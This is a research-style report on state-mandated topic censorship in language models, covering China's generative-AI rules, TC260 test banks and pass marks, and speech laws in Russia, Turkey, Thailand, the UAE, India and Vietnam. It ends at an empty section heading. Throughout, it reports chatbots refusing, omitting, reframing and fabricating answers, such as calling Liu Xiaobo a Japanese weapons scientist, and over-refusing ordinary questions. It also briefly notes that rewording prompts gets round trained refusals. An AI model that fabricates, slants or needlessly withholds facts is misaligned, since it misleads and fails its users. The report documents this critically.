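# State-mandated topic censorship in language models and its effects on retrieval and knowledge applications

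## What state-mandated topic censorship is and where it can act in a language model service

State-mandated topic censorship occurs when a company restricts what a language model says on a subject because a government requires it to. A language model is the software that takes in text and writes replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. China has the most developed rules of this kind. Fortune (2025) reported, for example, how the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot responded to a question about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, where troops killed hundreds of pro-democracy protesters in 1989. The app began to type out an account of the massacre, then deleted it and showed a stock phrase: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

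This report defines censorship as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) does, as "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion". The state sets the restrictions, and a private company has to turn them into something software can apply. Chinese authorities already governed social media this way. Platforms remove posts, and the regulator can fine or close a platform that doesn't.

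Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a company has a larger part in censorship when it makes a model than when it runs a platform. A platform decides whether a post that somebody else wrote may circulate, while a model developer decides what the system will write at all, so a restriction can reach private drafting and translating as well as publication. Restrictions on a model are also harder to observe, because only the person who asked the question sees a refusal, whereas outsiders can find and count deleted posts.

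### The parts of a language model service

In pre-training, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous collection of text, and it acquires most of its knowledge this way. Developers can restrict a subject at this stage by leaving out documents about it. A government can have a similar effect without contacting the developer. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left little about protests and other collective action in the Chinese-language text that developers collect. However, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can completely filter collections of this size, and that a model can make up a forbidden statement even if it never appeared in the training text.

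Post-training comes next and teaches the model how to behave, including what to decline. The developer first trains the model on examples of instructions and suitable responses, then uses reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts it towards the kind that score well. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company's own account of its R1 model, describes how it scored answers for safety. The company gathered 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under its guidelines, and trained a separate scoring model on them. The procedure works the same way whatever the guidelines forbid. If they marked an accurate account of Tiananmen as unsafe, training would push the model away from giving one, just as it does with instructions for building a bomb.

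Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. To offer a service, an operator runs that file on servers and puts other software around it. The operator usually places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that users do not normally see, before every conversation. The operator can tell the model to avoid a subject with one sentence in this prompt and can change that sentence at any time, though the model may not always comply.

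A filter is software outside the model that inspects a question, search results or an answer and can block them. In DeepSeek's official service, software compares each question with a list of keywords. If a word matches, the system sends the exchange and a set of safety standards to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and uses the result to decide whether to retract the exchange. The standards cover discrimination, weapons and drugs, and also require compliance with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". A single filter can therefore enforce both an ordinary safety rule and a political one, and a user whose answer is retracted cannot tell which rule was responsible. According to Ablove and colleagues, Chinese companies have a good reason not to rely on post-training alone, because users can get round trained refusals by rewording a prompt, and a company under a strictly enforced law cannot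 tolerate many such failures.

Many services also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of documents, the retrieval corpus, for passages relevant to the user's question. It adds the best matches to the input of the model, called the generator, which writes an answer from them. The corpus may be the open web, as in AI search, or a hospital's or law firm's own files. RAG gives the model access to newer or more specialised facts than its training text contains, but it also creates more places where censorship can act. A document may never enter the corpus, or the search engine may leave it out of the results. A filter may end the exchange after the search. Ablove and colleagues observed this in DeepSeek, Baidu's chatbot and Moonshot AI's Kimi, before any of the answer had reached the user. The generator may also receive the document but omit its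 contents from the answer.

### The same model in an app, through an API and as a download

The layers a user encounters depend on how they access the model. The maker's own app or website includes all of them. An application programming interface (API) lets another company's software send questions to a model that the maker still runs. That company supplies its own system prompt, and the maker decides which filters stay on. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the maker's filters.

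Differences between the app and the API also occur outside China, and need not involve a state order. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini and ChatGPT with 100 sensitive statements in October 2025, through both the website and the API. The human annotators and both AI judges found the website more restricted more often than the API, but their counts differed widely. For ChatGPT, the humans found tighter moderation on the website in 3 cases and on the API in 1, while one AI judge, Claude Haiku, counted 78 and 5. The effect is small by the human count, and an outside test cannot establish whether it comes from policy or a technical difference.

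Testing for censorship through an API can miss what ordinary users experience. Pan and Xu sent their questions through APIs, but when they tried services by hand, they found that certain prompts led Ernie Bot, Baidu's chatbot, to suggest a change of topic and then erase the whole conversation from the user's history.

A downloaded model runs without the maker's filters but keeps whatever training put into its weights. DeepSeek-AI tested R1 with and without its filter on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harm and ethics. R1 rejected 5.6% of them on its own and 27.3% with the filter. The questions were a general safety test, so the results do not show how much the filter contributes to political refusals. A small trial in Interconnected's *Was Zuck right about Chinese AI models* comes closer to measuring that. DeepSeek-v2 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, both run locally, gave substantive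 answers to two questions that DeepSeek's official chat declined.

Downloaded models can still be censored. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that R1, a later DeepSeek model, still withheld answers on Chinese politics when run privately. According to Liu and colleagues, enforcement in the serving software affects only the provider's own service, whereas a restriction in the weights is carried into every copy of the model and every product built on one. A firm that downloads R1 to search its own archive therefore avoids DeepSeek's keyword list, but not the restrictions in R1's weights.

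### What a censored answer looks like

The most visible form of censorship is refusal, in which the service declines a question with an answer, error message or stock phrase. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) use the wording of refusals as a clue to their origin. An error message, or the same sentence in reply to many different questions, suggests a filter, while wording that varies between replies suggests post-training. This clue is weak for R1, which gives formulaic replies even without DeepSeek's filter around it.

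Omission is when an answer leaves out facts central to the question. Pan and Xu, who call this avoidance, asked models about the Chinese government's censorship of the internet. One Chinese model did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and instead wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" in order to "create a clean space".

That reply also does some reframing, which some papers call steering. Reframing means replacing or outweighing the documented record with the state's account. R1's response to a question about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement is a purer example. The response described Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and looked forward to reunification under the Communist Party. Of the roughly 10,000 prompts in Naseh and colleagues' collection that triggered censorship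 in R1, 97.3% drew a standardised pro-government answer like this one and 2.7% drew an explicit refusal.

A program that searches replies for words like "sorry" and "cannot" would classify nearly all of those answers as normal. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that interpret images, therefore scores refusal and reframing separately. It gives the example of a model that describes the photograph of "Tank Man", the lone protester of 1989, as "a military parade". Unlike a refusal, such an answer does not alert the user to look elsewhere.

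Pan and Xu also recorded a reply that disputes the question, a pattern they call refutation. When they asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, the model answered that there was "no official information in China indicating that he is a democracy activist", added that individuals should obey national laws, and invited the user to provide more context. This reply is part refusal and part reframing, as are many real answers.

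Fabrication replaces true information with false information. Liu Xiaobo called for an end to single-party rule in China, was imprisoned by the Chinese government, and won the Nobel Peace Prize. One Chinese model's response to Pan and Xu described him as "a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology".

Research papers often divide this censorship into "hard" and "soft", but they disagree on where soft censorship begins. Noels and colleagues use "soft censorship" only for leaving out facts that most other models mention. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, applies the term to evasive or deflecting replies.

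### Telling it apart from other causes

Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests for safety reasons, such as instructions for making explosives. Naseh and colleagues distinguish these refusals from others by comparing models. They call a refusal "global" censorship if R1 and models from other companies all refuse, and "local" censorship if only R1 does. The two kinds are hard to separate when a prompt is both harmful and politically sensitive. OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83% of an older collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, because a large share of them asked for something harmful in its own right. When a Chinese model refuses one of those, either a safety rule or a censorship rule would explain it. Varying the severity of the request can help distinguish the two. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026),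 Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as requests became more extreme, as expected of a safety rule, while Chinese models refused questions on Tiananmen however the researcher framed them.

A wrong answer may also come from ignorance, since models often invent facts, or hallucinate, where their training text was thin. This makes the "Japanese scientist" answer hard to classify. Pan and Xu treat completely inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship, though they acknowledge that hallucination can also produce them. Noels and colleagues exclude hallucinations from their count of refusals, since a provider is unlikely to steer its model into making things up. Excluding them seems right when judging a single answer, but a pattern of such errors confined to people whom the state has tried to erase would be stronger evidence of censorship.

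Even then, the company might have done nothing except train on the available text. Bias inherited from data falls outside the definition, even if a state shaped the data, because no government has required the company to restrict its model. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funded to advise on content moderation, published a study of political speech in AI models. According to AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticizing Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Claude may have absorbed caution from text about countries where such criticism is dangerous, or Anthropic, an American company, may have introduced it in post-training,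 and the refusals alone are consistent with either explanation.

Finally, state-mandated censorship differs from a company's own policy, though the two are hard to tell apart when a government is the paying customer. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (2026) describes a custom chatbot for the United Arab Emirates. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Adapting a model to a country is not censorship in itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization*, for example, describes a ChatGPT pilot for Estonian students that incorporates the local curriculum. A customer's wish is also not a legal order, since a supplier can turn the contract down. But G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, so the distinction between client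 and regulator may not mean much there. OpenAI's plan for the ordinary ChatGPT in the UAE is a much clearer case of state-mandated censorship, because the company intends to restrict content that Emirati law prohibits. It also intends to tell users when it does so.

Few users anywhere get such a notice, and asking governments has not helped. In *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, Asare-Kyei (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, of which she is a member, filed freedom of information requests in five countries about official pressure on chatbots, and the governments declined all of them. China's government, by contrast, has published its main requirements for generative AI since 2023.

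## China's rules for generative AI and how companies are tested on them

China's main rules for generative AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August.

Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", a set of twelve official values that includes patriotism and harmony. It also prohibits content that other laws already forbid, including incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, incitement to separatism, and content that endangers national security, harms "the nation's image" or undermines national unity and social stability. The same list covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and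 "fake and harmful information".

No article mentions Tiananmen, Taiwan or any other subject by name, so companies have to work out which subjects the rules cover. Article 9 makes a provider responsible for its service's output as the "producer" of online content, so companies also bear the risk of getting this wrong. When a provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating the content, remove it, report to the regulator and correct the model through further training, which takes more than adding a word to a filter.

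Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The Measures do not define that phrase, which could describe any general chatbot. Pan and Xu describe filing as government approval before release. Article 19 obliges providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors.

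Article 21 applies the penalties in older laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn or criticise a company or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, a draft from April 2023 would have put every model through a government safety review and threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The final text limited the review to services open to the public and dropped the fine, which would have cost a large company far less than a suspension.

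### Which services and models the rules cover

The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including those sold through an API. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore study an unrestricted model, but loses the exemption if it puts that model into a public app.

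The Measures do not cover services to users outside the mainland, so a Chinese company that served only customers in France or Hong Kong would have no duties under them. Under Article 20, the CAC is to have other agencies take "technical measures", which would include blocking, against foreign services that reach mainland users and break the rules. Pan and Xu note that China had already begun to block ChatGPT in February 2023. A foreign company can also choose to comply. Apple extended its filing for Apple Intelligence to its tablets and laptops, according to a headline alongside a report on new filings from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

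The Measures do not mention downloadable weights. It is unclear whether publishing weights counts as providing a service, but whoever runs them for the mainland public becomes the provider. A 2024 technical document, described below, partly filled this gap by requiring any company building on another firm's foundation model to choose one that the firm had filed with the regulator. A developer that wanted Chinese companies to build on its open-weight model therefore had a reason to file it.

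The national standard that followed in 2025 does not repeat that clause in the same form, but it adds rules for models that run on a phone or other device. The provider must check the output against a keyword list on the device, keep logs, and update the list when the device is online. These rules apply to a company that sells a phone with a built-in assistant, but not to a hobbyist who downloads a model for private use.

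### The standards behind the security assessment

The detailed instructions a company needs to test a model for "harming the nation's image" come from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. In February 2024 it published *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (basic security requirements for generative AI services), numbered TC260-003. Its successor is national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The new standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept most of the earlier document's numerical requirements. Baidu and Alibaba helped draft both texts, alongside government bodies and universities, and DeepSeek joined them for the 2025 standard.

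Both texts list 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values and closely follow the wording of Article 4. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate content and unhelpful content in sensitive uses such as medicine.

The company then builds a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it weekly. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, so the company decides what most of the list covers. There is no minimum for privacy or commercial violations. The lists are secret, but they most likely include Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet, Taiwan and the names of top leaders, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political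 alignment* (2026) by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies.

The company also writes three banks of test questions and updates them every month. The numbers below are the same in TC260-003 and the 2025 standard.

| Question bank | Minimum size | What it must cover | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
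| Questions to refuse | 500 | The 17 core-values and discrimination risks, with at least 20 questions on each | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 13 subjects, including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

Companies may not train a model on a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes the core-values risks. A manual check of at least 4,000 training items must find 96% of them acceptable. TC260-003 also banned training on any information that Chinese law requires networks to block. A companion standard covers pre-training and fine-tuning data in more detail. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, translated a draft of it as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial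 Intelligence Pre-Training* and notes in the introduction that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

Both texts also require companies to monitor users. TC260-003 required a company to take action, such as suspending the user, when someone entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company set the number but requires it to announce the rule to users. Companies must also employ monitoring staff, whose duties include keeping up with national policy.

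The legal force of these numbers is not entirely clear. TC260-003 recommends sizes for the keyword list and question banks, and a company that misses them can still be judged compliant overall, but the pass marks are requirements. In the 2025 standard, the 90% mark is in the main text, while the two refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". The letters GB/T in the standard's name denote a recommended standard.

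CEIAS argues that the standards are "not merely advisory", because companies need approval to launch. The filing procedure supports this. Under TC260-003, a company had to file an assessment report signed by its legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the legal review. It could report that it had failed a requirement, but it had to explain why. CSET, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

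### What the pass marks reward

The bank of questions to refuse must contain at least 20 questions on each of 17 risks, or 340 in total. The company can distribute the remaining 160 of the 500 as it likes. If testers draw 300 questions from this bank, the model has to refuse at least 285. If they draw 300 from the bank of questions to answer, it may refuse at most 15. A model that refuses everything or answers everything will therefore fail one of the tests. To pass both, it has to recognise which questions the company has marked as forbidden and answer the rest.

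A model can pass the refusal tests without telling the truth in every answer, because the tests count refusals and do not check whether answers are complete. Suppose a model is asked about the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's industrialisation campaign of 1958. If it refuses, it uses up one of its 15 permitted refusals. If it describes the Party's responsibility in detail, an assessor checking generated content may decide that the answer harms the national image. An answer that follows the official account avoids both problems.

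The thresholds therefore favour omission and reframing over refusal on any subject a company has to let its model discuss. TC260-003 also encouraged this by requiring providers to check users' input and guide the model towards "positive" content. This would help explain why almost all of R1's censored answers in Naseh and colleagues' collection were pro-government statements rather than refusals, though it doesn't prove that the standard caused them.

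The limit on refusals can also let a model refuse every question on a subject and still usually pass. Suppose that a company has the minimum 500 questions in its bank of questions the model should answer, and 20 of them concern Chinese history. A model that refused only those 20 would refuse 4% of the bank. In a random sample of 300, it would refuse 12 questions on average and stay within the limit of 15 about 95% of the time. With a bank of 1,000 questions, it could refuse two subjects of that size and still usually pass. Similarly, a model that answered all 20 questions on a single forbidden risk would usually pass the test of questions it should refuse.

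Outside the test, companies have more reason to refuse than to answer, because a forbidden answer can lead to penalties under Article 21, whereas the Measures set no specific penalty for an unnecessary refusal. However, the 2025 standard tells companies to refuse only questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others. Taken literally, this would require them to answer a neutral question about what happened at Tiananmen in 1989.

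When DeepSeek's chatbot refuses such a question, either the chatbot is over-refusing or the company treats the subject itself as illegal. Outsiders cannot tell which because they cannot see the question banks. According to CEIAS, companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves, so a model can stay below the 5% refusal ceiling and still refuse many harmless questions on subjects close to the forbidden ones.

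The 90% mark in the 2025 standard applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. Read literally, this definition means a company cannot pass by putting a strict filter around an unrestricted model. It would have to train the model itself to give acceptable answers, and the effects of that training would remain in any weights that people download.

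### Filings, audits and the "Clear and Bright" campaigns

According to Ablove and colleagues, in July 2023, before the Measures took effect, the authorities reportedly ordered two websites to stop offering generative AI because they did not meet the legal requirements. Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba received approval and released their first public products that August.

The regulator also tests models itself. Pan and Xu quote the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which reported that specialised CAC teams had audited language models "with a strong focus" on appropriate responses to politically sensitive questions. If that is accurate, politics counts for much more in the audits than in the list of 31 risks.

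A company files with the national regulator if it offers its own model to the public. If its app only calls a model that has already been filed, the company registers the app with a local office instead. According to Pan and Xu, companies completed 238 filings in 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 446 filings in 2025, bringing the total to 748 services, plus 435 registered apps. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gave totals of 1,112 services and 731 apps as of the end of August 2026.

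The latest count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps as of 31 October. Companies completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Each app must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. The totals include only successes, so they don't show how many companies failed, withdrew or had to retrain a model first.

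After release, the CAC runs inspection campaigns called "Clear and Bright" (Qinglang in Chinese). The campaign against "abuse of AI technology" began on 30 April 2025 and was due to last three months (Wininger, 2025, *China Launches Special Campaign*). Its first phase dealt with illegal AI applications, the labelling of AI-generated material and platforms' ability to detect it. *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025) reports that by 20 June the regulator had also removed more than 960,000 pieces of content and acted against over 3,700 accounts. Jiang describes misuse such as deepfakes as the main target, and the totals do not separate political material from fraud or pornography.

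According to a passage of the CAC's own account of the campaign, translated by Pan and Xu, the model developer Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for collecting text from the web. Two other companies, 360 and DeepInsight Technology, adjusted the models they use to recognise meaning, to block "politically sensitive and pornographic content" more accurately. The CAC thus claimed credit for changes to both training data and filters. It did not explain what made a source questionable or publish test results from before and after the changes.

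The link between the rules and how models respond is therefore plausible but not proven. Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot establish this link, although the one Chinese model they tested from before the Measures refused far less than the later ones. In Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, compares how two versions of DeepSeek's R1 answered questions about China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea. The original answered in detail, with a slight lean towards the official view. The May 2025 update gave less information and defended China's position much more firmly. DeepSeek released the update during the campaign, which suggests a connection, but it could have had other reasons for the change.

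The CAC launched another campaign in 2026, this time with the Ministry of Public Security and other agencies. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) reports that it also covered applications that violate privacy or intellectual property. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) records the first results, from 6 July, in an investigation involving Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu and DeepSeek. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), an automatically generated summary, gives later totals of 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. As in 2025, such totals provide little information about political censorship.

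In November 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China still cited the Measures, which remain "interim" in name, as the basis for filing. Newer rules have extended regulation to more kinds of product. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's guide to Chinese AI regulation, lists measures issued in 2026 on services that imitate human interaction. The 133 services that completed filing in September and October included one of this kind and three that run on phones.

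### The government's reasons and its critics' reply

The Chinese government explained the Measures in an official question-and-answer text, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. It said they followed instructions from Xi Jinping, who had told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, to value the development of general AI, encourage innovation and guard against risks. It also said the technology had led to false information, violations of personal data rights, data security problems and discrimination. It presented the Measures as a way to carry out existing laws and protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights.

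The emphasis on development reflects a real goal. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* describes AI as a strategic priority and a point of national pride for the Communist Party. To achieve that goal, the government needs chatbots that people want to use, which would explain why the standards limit unnecessary refusals.

Most of the standard also fits the official reasons. Its rules on privacy, discrimination and intellectual property would be familiar in many democracies, and 23 of the 31 risks fall outside the core-values group. However, the bank of questions to refuse does not have to cover privacy or intellectual property. It must include at least 180 questions on discrimination and 160 on core-values violations, which range from terrorism and pornography to subversion and separatism.

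Free-expression advocates object most to the withholding of accurate information. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts on around 30 topics. The chatbots refused to answer or gave cautious answers in line with the official narrative, and asking in English, French or Japanese made almost no difference. When the testers asked DeepSeek about a current controversy, it replied that the government's priority was to protect people's lives and health and that an investigation was under way. It answered follow-up questions about who was responsible just as vaguely.

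The official concern about false information cannot justify withholding true information of this kind. Protecting national security or social stability might, but the Measures leave the authorities to decide what threatens either and make no exception for true statements.

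## Speech rules in other jurisdictions that reach language models

Outside China, few governments have written rules on what a chatbot may say about politics. Most of the law that reaches language models is general speech law written for people, newspapers and websites. A few governments have added rules for AI, and the United States has set conditions on the models its own agencies buy. These rules differ in what they forbid, whom they bind and whether they apply before or after a model's release. The evidence that they change a model's answers also varies, and for several rules there is none.

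### General speech law in Russia, Turkey, Thailand and the UAE

Russia's parliament added Article 207.3 to the Criminal Code in March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It punishes "knowingly false" public statements about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison in the most serious cases, and Article 280.3 punishes repeatedly "discrediting" them. Another 2022 law bans "propaganda" of non-traditional sexual relations to any audience. In November 2023 the Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist, although no organisation has that name. These laws apply after publication, to whoever spreads the material. They do not mention language models, so a company has to guess whether a court would hold it responsible for what its chatbot writes.

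Russian companies appear to have taken a cautious view of what their chatbots may legally say. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) describes a complaint by Valery Fadeyev, head of the Presidential Human Rights Council. Two Russian assistants, Yandex's Alisa and VKontakte's Marusia, had refused to discuss the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk or the 2022 massacre of civilians in Bucha. ChatGPT gave both sides, which surprised Fadeyev. Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, responded that avoiding the answer was "the best thing we can do for now", according to a copy of the story on Nordot, and hinted that a wrong answer could lead to prosecution. His response is unusually direct evidence of a link between a law and a model's behaviour, because it comes from a manager responsible for the model.

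Both officials wanted the chatbots to answer. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, had called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" that same month for dodging questions about American seizures of Russian assets and about the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera, The Moscow Times also reported. He presumably wanted patriotic answers. Vague laws with heavy penalties had made the companies refuse more questions than the government liked.

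An image generator shows the same pattern. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) compared the Russian model Kandinsky with the American Midjourney on prompts about the war in Ukraine. Midjourney produced an image for every prompt, while Kandinsky blocked 49%. The blocked prompts included ones about Russia's "liberation" of Ukrainian cities, the Kremlin's own term. A filter that reacts to sensitive words regardless of viewpoint would produce this result.

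The evidence on text models also suggests the use of filters. Noels and colleagues found that YandexGPT and GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia, partly with stock phrases. In a test described in The Kyiv Independent, Yandex's assistant wrote an answer about the war and replaced it with a refusal seconds later. In *Iva's Shortform*, Iva ran the open-weight GigaChat 3 outside Sberbank's service and asked it 21 sensitive questions. It refused two in English and three in Russian, and gave three answers with a pro-Russian slant, all in Russian. Alibaba's Qwen gave slanted answers to 19 of 21 questions on Chinese subjects in each language. This was a quick check in which another model wrote the questions and judged the answers, but it suggests that Russian companies have trained less of the censorship into the weights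 than Chinese companies have.

On 8 July 2026 Russia's State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a framework law on AI that creates two categories of approved model, "sovereign" and "national". Both must be developed by Russian companies, but a national model may include foreign open-source components. According to *俄国家杜马通过人工智能监管法案* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, both must pass a check that they conform to Russian law and to "traditional spiritual and moral values". The law covers models with at least a billion parameters and lets their developers train on state data.

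A model needs the check only to obtain one of the two statuses. However, according to a news post on Linux.org.ru (2026), some users will have to adopt approved models, with a transition until September 2032 for systems already in place. Most of the law was due to take effect on 1 September 2026 and the rest on 1 March 2027, subject to approval by the upper house and the president. The government still had to write the detailed rules, and nobody can measure the check's effect on answers until it decides how to test a model for moral values.

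In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted profane public replies to users on the social network X about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. Insulting the president is a crime under Article 299 of Turkey's penal code, with a maximum sentence of four years in prison. On 9 July, in response to these replies, the Ankara 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace blocked access to some of Grok's content. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reported that this was the first such order against an AI tool in Turkey.

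According to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account*, the Turkish order covered only 50 posts and relied on Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, which permits blocking to protect national security and public order. X deleted some of the posts and hid others only from users in Turkey. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) found Grok still accessible in the country days later, although Mediaite's *Turkey Bans Elon Musk’s Grok AI Chatbot for ‘Insulting’ President Erdoğan* had described an outright ban that the telecoms regulator "swiftly enforced". In September 2025, a court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account, but X had not applied it when Nazli (2025) reported the ruling in *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*. That block would not have affected the separate Grok chatbot inside X.

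It is much less clear whether Turkey changed the model. xAI announced that it had acted against hate speech after learning of the posts, and Bianet reports that the company reversed a temporary change that had loosened Grok's content filters. But Grok had also praised Hitler that week, which gave xAI a reason to tighten the filters regardless of what Turkey did. When Global Voices asked about the ruling, Grok replied that it was still available to Turkish users "with a bit more caution", but a chatbot's account of its own settings is poor evidence.

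Thailand's law is stricter, but no comparable court order is publicly known. Section 112 of its Criminal Code, the lèse-majesté law, sets a prison term of three to fifteen years for each offence of defaming, insulting or threatening the king, queen, heir or regent. It too applies after the fact and was not written with software in mind. The main sign that it affects language models comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited lèse-majesté when it declined to write a flyer against the king. The request came from Australia and went mainly to American servers, so Thai law did not oblige Google to refuse it.

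The United Arab Emirates' 2021 cybercrime law makes it an offence to publish material online that mocks the state, its institutions or its founding leaders, or harms their reputation, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. OpenAI has announced that it plans to restrict content prohibited by Emirati law in the ordinary version of ChatGPT there. The plan does not specify which subjects OpenAI will treat as prohibited, so an audit would have to compare answers inside and outside the country to find out.

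### AI rules in India and Vietnam

India came close to requiring government approval before AI models could be released, but withdrew the idea within two weeks. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. A government minister publicly accused Google of breaking India's rules for internet intermediaries. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms that their AI models must not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. It also told them to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to Indian users.

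After objections from technology companies, the ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. It dropped the permission requirement, asked for labels warning that a model may be unreliable, and kept the language on bias and elections. An advisory is not legislation, and lawyers disputed whether the ministry had the power to impose these duties. Amendments to the intermediary rules in February 2026 are binding, but they concern the labelling and fast removal of synthetic images, audio and video, and do little about a chatbot's written answers.

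Google announced in March 2024 that Gemini would decline many election questions in India. The timing is consistent with government pressure, but also with company policy, because Google had promised similar limits for the American election in December 2023 and later applied them in other countries. To separate the two explanations, an auditor would have needed to ask Gemini about Modi and comparable foreign leaders both before and after an Indian minister's complaint.

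Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026. It sorts AI systems by risk, like the European Union's AI Act, and prohibits using AI to make or spread fake content that could seriously harm national security or public order. Vietnam's cybersecurity law restricts speech more broadly. The 2018 statute defined propaganda against the state to include defaming the authorities and insulting leaders and national heroes, and gave service providers 24 hours to delete such material after a government request. Lawmakers have since replaced that statute with a consolidated one.

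On paper, Vietnam's law is closer to the Chinese rules than anything in India, since it protects the ruling party's reputation and puts duties on companies. But Vietnam has no equivalent of China's question banks and pass marks. No published audit has isolated the law's effect on a model, so the lack of findings does not show that the law has no effect.

### Unlawful speech in democracies

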